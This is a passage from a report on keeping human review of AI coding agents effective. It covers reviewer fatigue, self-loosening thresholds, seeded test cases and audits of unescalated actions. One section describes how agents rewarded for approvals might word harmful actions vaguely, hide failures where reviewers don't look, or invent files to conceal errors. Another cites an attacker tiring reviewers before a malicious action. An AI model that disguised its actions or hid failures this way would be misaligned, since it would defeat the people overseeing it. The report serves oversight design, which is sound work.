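IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes this happening with cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. To check attention, the car measured turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it showed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial. If the driver did none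 of these, the car gave stronger warnings, and finally slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over a month and about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose 26%, while the number of stronger warnings per 1,000 miles fell 64%. The share of reminders that led to a stronger warning therefore fell about 71% (0.36 ÷ 1.26 = 0.29). Drivers had learned how quickly they needed to respond. In the seconds around the reminders, they also looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before.

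Someone tracking only the stronger warnings would have concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive. The reminders did change drivers' behavior, but the sensor measured force on the wheel, which a driver can apply while reading a phone. About half of the reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, so many probably seemed pointless.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), published in a transport psychology journal, has a small sample, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot. IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of 29 people who drove a Volvo with a similar system, found that distraction rose over four weeks in two of three groups and was high from the start in the third.

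If a company requires reviewers to spend ten seconds on each escalation, a reviewer might open the request, answer an email, and approve it when the ten seconds are up. Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking review times, since a drop with no change in approval rates can be a sign of fading attention. But they warn that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to meet it. Review times are likely to be more useful if nobody sets them as a target.

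### When approvals move the threshold

Some systems are designed to adjust their thresholds using reviewers' past decisions, without a person deciding on each change. Salerno and colleagues mention a proposed system, Hedwig, that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for input. This approach can remove unnecessary prompts, but it can also count approvals that reviewers gave without paying attention as evidence that an action is safe.

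Suppose an operator scores actions for risk from 0 to 100 and escalates everything that scores 60 or more. To save time, the software stops escalating a band of scores once reviewers have approved more than 95% of the escalations in it. Suppose also that 10% of the actions in the 60 to 70 band are harmful, and that reviewers never reject a harmless action.

A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions approves 91% of the band, so the threshold doesn't change. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate among the testers in Anthropic's experiment, approves 98.6% of the same band, so the software loosens the threshold by raising it to 70. The rule loosens the threshold for any reviewer who catches fewer than half of the harmful actions in the band.

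The software then applies the same rule to the next band, where the actions are probably more dangerous. The table shows the share of escalations that each reviewer would approve.

| Share of the band that is harmful | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 98.6% |
| 20% | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 95.9% |
| 40% | 64.0% | 94.6% |

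With the careful reviewer, the threshold stops rising when it reaches a band in which about 6% of actions are harmful. With the inattentive one, it keeps rising until about 37% are. (Both figures come from dividing 5% by the reviewer's catch rate.)

Ending these reviews does less immediate harm than it seems to. If the band contains 100 harmful actions, the inattentive reviewer was stopping only about 14 of them, so about 14 more get through. A lighter load might even help this reviewer pay more attention to the remaining escalations, which would slow the loop. The greater harm comes later, because a better reviewer, or the same one after a rest, no longer gets the chance to stop the other 86.

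Claude Code's overall approval rate rose from 93% to 97% between March and August 2026. A test like this with a 95% cutoff, applied to all prompts together, would have left the threshold unchanged in March and loosened it by August. Clicking "don't ask again" applies an even weaker test, because it turns a single approval into a rule.

An operator could make the loop safer by counting an approval only if there is separate evidence that the reviewer was paying attention.

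### The outcomes nobody records

A loosened threshold is also hard to correct because of the selective labels problem. An operator learns whether an action was harmful mainly when somebody reviews it, and a looser threshold means fewer actions are reviewed, so the operator sees less evidence that the threshold is wrong.

In the example at the start of the report, the reviewer rejects six harmful actions and five harmless ones. An operator who treats every rejected action as harmful will count 11 harmful actions in the records, all of which the threshold escalated. The threshold's hit rate will therefore appear to be 100%, when it is 80%.

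In the records, the two harmful actions that the threshold missed have no label, and the two that the reviewer approved are labelled safe. If the operator retrains the risk scorer on the reviewer's decisions, the scorer will learn that actions like the approved ones are safe. With a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, about seven of the eight escalated ones would go into the training data as safe. If the operator also labelled every unescalated action as safe because nobody complained, the two that the threshold missed would go in as safe too.

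Operators are more likely to discover that a threshold is too strict than that it is too loose. If it is too strict, reviewers see the extra actions, find that most are harmless, and have a reason to loosen it again. If it is too loose, reviewers no longer judge the actions it newly lets through, so a rule that adjusts the threshold automatically has no decisions there to count and can't tighten it again. U.S. Bank had filled this gap by testing cases below its threshold. After it stopped the tests, its ordinary alerts covered only the cases it had chosen to look at.

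People discover some harm without any review. Zhong and colleagues examined file-damage reports that recorded when the user found out, and 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers and typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. An operator who waits for complaints will therefore learn more about deleted files than about leaked secrets. Reviewing a random sample of the actions that ran without escalation is more reliable.

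### Approvals as training rewards

Approvals can also change the agent. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by measures such as how many tasks users accept. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success, tired reviewers will teach the agent to produce work that discourages scrutiny.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each approved action and 0 for each rejected one, and it proposes deleting a folder that the user still needs. If it describes the deletion plainly, reviewers reject it half the time, so the average reward is 0.5. If it calls the deletion "routine cleanup", they reject it 10% of the time, so the average reward is 0.9. Training will favour the second description, although the action is the same.

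In signal detection terms, the training makes harmful actions look more like harmless ones. If reviewers reject 5% of harmless actions throughout, their sensitivity (d′) falls from about 1.6 to 0.4 when the agent switches to the vaguer description. The reviewers are no more tired or careless than before. Showing them which files the command will delete might restore their sensitivity, but recalibrating the risk score or escalating fewer actions wouldn't.

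Developers don't have to intend any of this. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it can happen whenever what developers measure, such as approval, differs from what they want, such as a correct action that somebody has examined. The agent might produce more confident summaries, or simpler plans that are easier to skim. If it can predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect, it could also put its failures there.

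This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They cite indirect evidence, such as users' preference for chatbots that agree with them and a study in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or reporting unsupported results. Nobody in that work trained a coding agent on approvals from tired reviewers and measured the effect. Its size would also depend on what else the developers rewarded. An agent that loses more reward for a failed test or a deleted file than it gains from an approval has less reason to mislead anyone.

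Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. If the agent's summaries become shorter and more confident late in a session, it may be adapting to a reviewer who has stopped reading.

### When loosening is good practice

An operator who removes needless escalations is using the threshold properly. Suppose a reviewer receives 108 escalations a day, nine of them harmful, and 60 of the harmless ones are for the same read-only command, which lists the files in a project. A rule that allows only that command cuts the escalations to 48 and keeps all nine harmful ones. Precision rises from 8% to 19%, and the reviewer has more than twice as long for each remaining decision.

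A rule that allows every Python command could remove just as many prompts, but it would also let through any harmful action the agent wrote in Python. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code still applies narrow allow-rules but sets aside any that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Commands that the broad rules would have allowed go to the classifier instead. The broad rules stay in the user's settings and apply again in other modes.

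Repeated approvals can help an operator find useful narrow rules, as long as a person confirms them. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could suggest allowing messages to that colleague while still asking about new recipients. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* proposes this, along with a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel.

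It can be hard to tell from a rule's wording how much it allows. A rule that allows `python3 setup.py` covers one command, but that command runs whatever `setup.py` contains, and the agent may be able to edit that file. Zhong and colleagues also describe attackers who used an approved command's options to write files or run their own code. Before adding a rule, an operator should therefore check what the command can change, including through other files it runs.

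Zhong and colleagues propose attaching the rules to files instead of commands. Their system, YoloFS, asks the user when a program tries to reach a protected location, whichever command it uses, and holds all changes to files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interactions with the user than the usual setup, and the agents succeeded just as often. YoloFS can't undo a password leak, so it must ask before a program reads a password. It also depends on a final review, and a user in a hurry could accept all the changes without reading them.

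## Testing whether reviewers still catch harmful actions

An operator can test whether reviewers still stop harmful actions by placing requests it knows to be harmful among the real escalations and checking whether reviewers reject them. These requests are called seeded test cases. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used one per person. An operator who keeps adding them can track the share that reviewers catch over time, even when the agent itself rarely proposes anything harmful. This method tests only the reviewers, so actions that are never escalated need separate audits.

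### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than 20 years. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and factory inspectors.

In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added a threat. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

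Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport. The machines were set to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. To test whether the screeners' scores on these images were valid, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

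Screeners caught 79% of the real items. Those whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Earlier evidence was weaker, as one data set showed a modest correlation and another showed none. Screeners also did better on projections than in covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real weapons. The score is more useful for comparing screeners or following a group over time.

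### Running the test on an agent's reviewers

An operator can build a realistic test case from a real escalation by changing the detail that makes it harmless and keeping the agent's usual wording. For example, the operator could replace the cache folder in a delete command with a folder of customer files.

Some harmful requests look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the reviewer can spot the problem only from the file's history. To test whether reviewers catch this kind of harm, the operator has to fake the earlier steps as well as the final request, and prepare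 answers in case the reviewer asks questions.

The operator also needs harmless test cases, made the same way as the harmful ones. Without them, reviewers could learn to treat anything slightly odd as a planted attack, and the operator would have no reliable measure of false alarms. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate because their system recorded only total rejections, many of which were for things like oversized bottles of liquid.

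Approving a seeded request must not execute anything. The software can give the request a mark that neither the reviewer nor the agent sees, and send the reviewer's answer to a log instead of the program that runs commands. A second safeguard, such as an account without permission to delete, protects against harm if the first fails. The operator should test both safeguards before any reviewer sees a seeded request. If the seed temporarily replaces a real request, the real one has to wait and then go through review, just as the airport screener looks at the bag again. The operator should also keep answers to seeds out of any data used to adjust the threshold or train the agent.

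Seeds should appear at random. If every thirtieth request is a seed, reviewers can learn to predict the next one. A 3% chance of a seed at each escalation prevents this, and also means that seeds early and late in a session go to comparable reviewers.

Random placement may still put few seeds in the busiest periods, when an attacker might strike. In one of Turan's simulations, an attacker tires the reviewer with harmless actions before attempting a malicious one. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the system escalated 88% of routine actions, and never if it escalated 26%. An operator could therefore place extra seeds after bursts of requests and report those results separately.

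A rejection counts as a hit and an approval as a miss. If the reviewer asks a question first, only the final decision should count. The reviewer should then learn promptly that it was a test, particularly after a rejection, because someone who believes they have found an attack may start locking accounts. A good debrief also points out the evidence that the action was harmful. It should come after the final decision, since Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that the machine projected nothing.

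### Reading a fall in the hit rate

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory, with its measures of sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), to study how people oversee AI. Suppose an operator tests the same reviewer in two periods:

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded harmful requests rejected | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless requests rejected | 10% | 2% |
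| d′ | 2.56 | 2.31 |
| c | 0 | 0.90 |

For the early period, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. For the later period, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is 2.31 and c is 0.90.

The reviewer now misses four times as many harmful requests, mostly because they are more inclined to approve requests. The change in c alone would have lowered the hit rate from 90% to 65%, while the change in d′ alone would have lowered it only to 88%.

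If c has shifted, the operator can try to change what reviewers expect and how harmful they think a miss is, by removing needless escalations, telling reviewers about harmful actions they approved, and explaining that an unnecessary rejection does less harm than a miss. A c of zero isn't always the right target, though. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who accept or reject an AI's advice, and finds that leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. For rare, severe harms, the damage from a miss can outweigh that gain in accuracy.

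When d′ drops, reviewers need better information or more skill. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, suggest asking whether overseers have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. If the prompt doesn't show where a file came from, training won't help much. If the prompt shows the source but reviewers overlook it, a clearer layout might help. If they notice the source but misjudge what it means, they need clearer standards, practice or feedback.

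Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of better information with 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful and six harmless requests through one of four interfaces. Their results give these values of d′ and c:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful rejected | Harmless rejected | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23 s |
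| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 s |

Reviewers with more information were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and also readier to reject requests, so one remedy can change both measures. The gap between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than in ordinary work, so the hit rates probably wouldn't apply there.

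Real screeners have shown much the same pattern as the reviewer in the worked example. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007) analysed data from 66 airline security screeners who examined X-ray images for four hours, or until they had seen 1,000. Hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the last, while a measure of sensitivity stayed about the same. The usual interpretation is that the screeners' criterion had shifted.

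But the screeners were also spending less time searching each image, and a shorter search can reduce both hits and false alarms. A break might help them more than being told to be more suspicious. Ghylin and colleagues cite a study of industrial inspectors in which three-minute breaks every 20 minutes improved performance, though only in two-hour daytime sessions. The EU limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, according to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which adds that little is known about how performance changes during those 20 minutes.

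A reviewer who stops reading some requests produces a different pattern. If the reviewer in the example kept the early standard but approved a third of requests without reading them, they would reject 60% of the harmful requests and 6.7% of the harmless ones. That gives a d′ of 1.75 and a c of 0.62. The hit rate is the same as in the later period above, but d′ is much lower, even though the reviewer has lost no skill. Before paying for training, an operator should check whether reviewers are opening the requests.

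### How many seeds are enough

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded harmful requests, the hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The reviewer might be missing most harmful requests or fewer than a quarter of them.

To compare two periods, an operator needs enough seeds in each to have a good chance of detecting a real change. The next table uses the usual standards of an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false positive.

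| Change in hit rate | Seeds needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 32 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 17% to 5% | 106 |

The last row shows a decline the size of the one in Anthropic's experiment. A reviewer who gets 108 escalations a day, 3% of them seeds, would see 106 seeds in about 33 working days. At 27 escalations a day, that would take about 131 days. Pooling a team's results is faster, but the team's average can hide one reviewer who approves everything. Repeated answers from the same few people carry less information than the same number from many people, so these seed counts are minimums.

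Detecting a large shift in criterion takes fewer seeds than detecting a small loss of sensitivity. With 20 seeds and about 1,000 harmless requests in each period, the rise in c in the worked example would have a 95% interval of very roughly 0.4 to 1.4, so the operator would know that the reviewer had become more willing to approve. The interval for the change in d′ would run from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 0.7, so the operator would not know whether the reviewer had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

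Ranking individuals takes more seeds still. Psychologists measure the reliability of a test as the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projections each screener would need in six months:

| Reliability | Suitable for | Projections needed, by half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 to 189 |
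| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about individuals | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | The preferred level for such decisions | 357 to 728 |

The number of projections needed for a reliable score rose over the four years because more screeners scored close to 100%, which left fewer differences to measure. In the final six months, no screener saw enough projections for a reliability of 0.9. If similar numbers applied to an agent's reviewers, someone with 27 escalations a day would need about a year to see 214 seeds, the average requirement for a reliability of 0.8. Few operators could fairly discipline a reviewer based on results like these.

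### Signs that don't need seeds

Seeds are slow to accumulate, so an operator may also want to track signs in the ordinary records.

Review time is most informative when the operator compares it with the complexity of the request. A reviewer who spends five seconds on both a one-line command and a 60-line script probably isn't reading the script. But review time can also fall because the work has become easier. In Hossain and colleagues' test, reviewers were about five seconds faster with the consequence-based interface than with the full log, and they approved no more harmful requests. Among Ghylin and colleagues' screeners, response times fell sharply between the first and second hours, but hits didn't fall significantly until later. A drop in review time is therefore a reason to send more seeds, but it isn't evidence of a miss.

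The rejection rate depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. Suppose 8% of escalations are harmful, and the reviewer rejects 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. The overall rejection rate is 9%. Either of two changes alone would lower it to 2.9%: the agent improves until only 1% of escalations are harmful, or the reviewer starts missing 87% of harmful escalations instead of 10%.

When reviewers request more information less often, it can mean that they are thinking less about each decision or that the prompt already answers their questions. If an operator replaced the short description in Hossain and colleagues' test with the full log, reviewers would probably ask fewer questions and catch more harmful actions. Reviewers can also ask more questions because the prompts have become more confusing.

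An operator can also send some requests to two reviewers independently and measure how often they agree. The raw rate is misleading because most requests are harmless. Two people who each approve 97% of requests at random, without reading them, agree 94% of the time. A measure called kappa (κ) corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, as with these two reviewers, and 1 when agreement is perfect. Even a high κ doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they may both miss the same harmful actions.

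### When the right answer is disputed

Low agreement can also mean that reviewers differ about how much risk is acceptable. Turan's three model-played reviewers had an overall agreement (Fleiss' κ) of 0.52. The cautious reviewer and the one strict on compliance agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with each of them (0.42 and 0.47). Fatigue and haste don't explain these differences, because models played the reviewers.

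The majority view of the three matched Turan's own labels only 74% of the time. If he had used his own labels to grade seeds, an attentive reviewer who always sided with the majority would have got about a quarter of them wrong. Langer and colleagues raise a similar problem about unfair decisions, since nobody can count the errors until someone chooses a standard of fairness.

An operator can avoid this by using only cases that several experts independently call harmful. Those cases are probably easier than the disputed ones, so the hit rate will overstate how often reviewers catch harmful actions in the hardest real decisions. The disputed cases are still useful for training, where reviewers can discuss them and the operator can write down a policy.

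### Objections to seeding

Seeding test cases can change a reviewer's hit rate, because it makes harmful requests more common. Suppose a reviewer gets about 101 escalations a day, of which 0.9 on average are harmful. Adding three seeds raises the harmful share from 0.9% to nearly 4%. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2.3 who minimizes wrong decisions would then catch about 40% of harmful requests, up from about 18%. The measured hit rate would therefore overstate the rate before seeding began.

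Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images partly to keep screeners vigilant, because real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise have little reason to expect one. The projections also give screeners regular feedback. If reviewers of an AI agent's requests can't tell seeded requests from real ones, the extra vigilance should help them catch harmful requests of both kinds. The operator has to keep seeding to keep this benefit, since the hit rate may fall if the seeds stop.

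But reviewers can learn to recognise seeds. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the machine had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had projected the threat onto a bag.

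The flaws seem to have inflated scores only slightly. A later study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), tested 83 other screeners on the same images and found that threats were easier to detect when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them. Without that flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Seeds for an agent's reviewers might be easier or harder to spot. An operator can check by mixing them with real harmful requests from past incidents and asking people who haven't seen either to pick out the fakes.

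Seeding is also workplace surveillance, and it involves deception. Operators can tell reviewers that tests take place without saying when, as the airport in Buser and colleagues' study did. They can also limit who sees individual results and use them for coaching rather than punishment. These measures don't remove the objection, since the employer is still recording people's mistakes. For a developer working alone, the company that makes the coding agent would run the tests, and it should at least ask permission before planting false requests in a customer's work.

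Reviewers and operators can both game a measured target. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Its average hit rate rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%, and continuing covert tests alongside the projections.

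A reviewer can raise their hit rate by rejecting anything unusual, so the operator should score harmless cases too. An operator who wants a good result can write harmful test actions that are easy to catch. In the UK, the defence technology company QinetiQ reviews the quality of the fake threat images shown to airport security screeners on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport ministry, as described in its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. A company that runs AI agents could likewise have someone outside the reviewing team write the test actions and report the results.

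## Tracking missed events and drift over time

An operator can't use the log of escalations to count the harmful actions that ran without one. Two opposite changes can even leave the same log. Suppose the reviewer in the example at the start of the report, who rejected six harmful actions a day, now rejects only three:

| | Harmful actions proposed | Escalated | Rejected | Ran without review | Total that went through |
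|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| The agent has improved | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The threshold has got worse | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

In both of the later cases, four harmful actions reach the reviewer, who rejects three. Seeded test cases would also give the same result, because the reviewer is as good as before. The operator can tell the cases apart only by checking actions that the threshold didn't escalate.

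### Auditing actions that ran without review

To track missed events, the operator draws a random sample from the full record of the agent's actions, and an auditor judges whether each one was harmful. The sample should include actions that ran under an allow-rule or with approvals switched off. The auditor shouldn't see the risk score, since a low score could sway the judgment. They should see what happened after the action, which a reviewer can't see when deciding whether to approve it. U.S. Bank ran a limited audit of this kind on cases just below its alert thresholds but later abandoned it.

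If the true share of harmful actions is p, the chance of finding none in n independent audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is almost exactly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator therefore needs about 3,000 audits that find no harmful actions. If one of the 3,000 actions is harmful, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 4,750 audits in total to make the same claim.

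A 0.1% rate of harmful actions among those not escalated may not be reassuring when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and escalates about 100, of which about one is harmful. If 0.1% of the other 900 are harmful, that adds 0.9 harmful actions a day, so the threshold could be missing nearly half of all harmful actions.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only 75% of harmful actions, the upper bound after a clean audit is 4/n instead of 3/n. If the 3,000 actions come from a few dozen long sessions, they carry less information than 3,000 unrelated ones, so taking a few actions from each of many sessions is better.

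At three minutes each, 3,000 audits take 150 hours, and they find harm only after it has happened. An operator can instead escalate a random 1% of the actions that score below the threshold, which adds about nine reviews a day in the running example. The reviewer then has a chance to stop any harmful actions, but a tired reviewer will miss some and make the count of them too low, so an expert should check the reviewer's decisions later.

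### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most harmful actions that escape a working threshold probably score just below it, so an auditor will find more of them by looking there. Suppose the agent has run 17,860 unescalated actions in a month of 20 working days, with escalation starting at a risk score of 60. The operator audits about a third of the actions that scored 40 to 59, but only one in 20 of the rest:

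| Risk score | Actions | Audited | Found harmful | Actions each audit stands for | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 59 | 1,860 | 600 | 9 | 3.1 | 28 |
| 0 to 39 | 16,000 | 800 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The estimate for the month is 48 harmful actions, or 0.27% of those that ran without review. Dividing the 10 findings by the 1,400 audits without applying the weights would give 0.71%, about 2.6 times the weighted estimate.

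The estimate is shaky, since a single finding among the low-scoring actions contributes 20 of the 48. If the true total is 40 (two a day, as in the running example), this design has a standard error of about 17 actions, compared with about 22 for a simple random sample of the same size. But moving too many audits towards the threshold makes the estimate less precise. With 1,200 audits near the threshold and 200 elsewhere, the standard error would be about 31, because each low-scoring finding would then stand for 80 actions.

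Some low-scoring actions have to stay in the audit sample. A scorer may give a new kind of attack a low score, such as 5, and an operator who audits only actions near the threshold would never see it.

### The share of harmful actions stopped

The operator can combine the audits with the seeded test cases to estimate the share of harmful actions that the threshold and reviewers together stop. This share is the threshold's hit rate multiplied by the reviewers' hit rate.

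Suppose that in the same month the reviewers rejected 120 real actions that an expert confirmed were harmful, and caught 75 of 100 seeded ones. If they catch real and seeded actions equally often, about 160 harmful actions must have reached them (120 ÷ 0.75). The audits suggest another 48 never reached them. The threshold's hit rate is therefore about 77% (160 ÷ 208), and the threshold and reviewers together stopped about 58% of harmful actions (0.77 × 0.75). The true share stopped in the running example is 60%.

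This product should be the main measure because either rate alone can improve while the system stops fewer harmful actions. A threshold that escalates everything has a perfect hit rate, and reviewers who see only a few obvious cases may also have a very high hit rate. In the earlier comparison of two thresholds, the cautious one escalated more of the harmful actions (90% against 70%), but the looser one, with fresher reviewers, led to more of them being stopped (63% against 54%).

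The calculation depends on the seeds being about as hard to spot as real harmful actions. An operator can check this by auditing a sample of the escalations that reviewers approved and counting their misses directly. The headline figure is a share, so it doesn't change when the agent proposes fewer harmful actions. The operator should therefore also report the estimated number that went through (88 in this month), along with a separate figure for severe harms.

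Even with 1,400 audits and 100 seeds, the 58% estimate is imprecise. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 74%, so a change of a few points from one month to the next is very little evidence of a real shift.

### Checking the score against fresh outcomes

A drop in the combined rate may come from the score itself. To check this, the operator recalculates the score's calibration on recently audited actions, with the same weights as before, and compares the result with that from an earlier period.

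The agent in the section on confidence scores was wrong on 7 of the 50 decisions it scored at 0.95. If a fresh sample of 50 contained 12 errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. If a fresh sample of 200 contained 48 errors, when the old rate predicted 28, the score would very probably have drifted.

The operator can then plot a new risk-coverage curve, which compares the agent's error rate with the share of decisions it makes alone, to see whether moving the threshold would help. If a higher confidence threshold brings the error rate back to 14%, the score still ranks decisions usefully, and the operator has to choose between more escalations and more errors. If the error rate is about 24% at every threshold, the score no longer separates good decisions from bad, and the operator needs a different score.

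The distribution of scores can give an earlier signal than the audits, because nobody has to label outcomes first. If the share of actions above the threshold falls from 11% to 6% in a week, either the work or the scorer has changed. But the signal is weaker and can't replace the audits, because scores can become unreliable while their distribution stays the same.

### How long an alarm takes

An operator who looks at a new figure every week needs a rule for which changes to investigate. Factories have used two such rules for decades. A control chart raises an alarm when a single week's result falls outside the range that chance would normally produce, usually three standard deviations from the average. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up smaller excesses until they pass a limit:

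new total = max(0, old total + this week's count − allowance)

Suppose the operator audits 500 randomly chosen unescalated actions each week. While the threshold catches 80% of harmful actions, the audits find an average of 1.1 harmful ones a week. At the start of week 5, a change in the agent's tasks cuts that share to 40%, and the average rises to 3.3. The operator sets an allowance of 2 findings a week and an alarm at a total of 4. The control chart's alarm is set at 5 findings in one week.

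| Week | Harmful actions found | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 (alarm) |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm after four weeks of worse performance, while the control chart hasn't raised one at all, because no single week reached five. These counts are only one possible run of luck. The long-run averages are:

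| | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Time between false alarms if nothing changes | 171 weeks | 268 weeks |
| Delay if the hit rate falls from 80% to 60% | 13 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Delay if the hit rate falls from 80% to 40% | 4 weeks | 3.5 weeks |

The cumulative sum does better on both counts here, but neither method is quick. It takes 3.5 weeks to detect the larger drop, and about 50 extra harmful actions go through in that time. The smaller drop can go undetected for more than two months. The audits also nearly double the amount of checking, adding 500 cases a week to about 535 escalations.

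Tracking more figures produces more false alarms. An operator who ran ten independent charts like this one would get a false alarm about every 27 weeks. The comparison period has to stay fixed, because if the operator resets the expected rate every month from the previous month's results, a slow decline may never set off an alarm.

### Finding the cause

An alarm doesn't show what went wrong. Reviewers' hit rate might fall in the same month that their workload rises, a new model arrives and the company starts a new product. The operator can separate these possible causes by randomly varying one of them.

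The operator could test the effect of workload by randomly giving each reviewer a light or heavy queue each day, with colleagues taking the surplus so that every escalation is still reviewed. The difference in hit rate on seeded cases would then measure the effect of workload alone. The comparison has to be between whole days, because fatigue from one escalation carries over to the next. The operator would need about 219 seeded cases at each workload to detect a fall from 78% to 66%, the size of the radiologists' decline.

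The operator can vary the threshold in the same way, such as by using a risk threshold of 60 in half of sessions and 50 in the other half. The audits measure the threshold's hit rate in each half, and the seeds measure the reviewers' hit rate. If the same people review both kinds of session, the extra escalations from the lower threshold tire them for both, so each reviewer should work with one threshold for a whole day or week. It is safer to compare the current threshold with a stricter one than with a looser one, which would let some harmful actions run for the sake of the experiment. It is also safer to keep escalating irreversible actions throughout.

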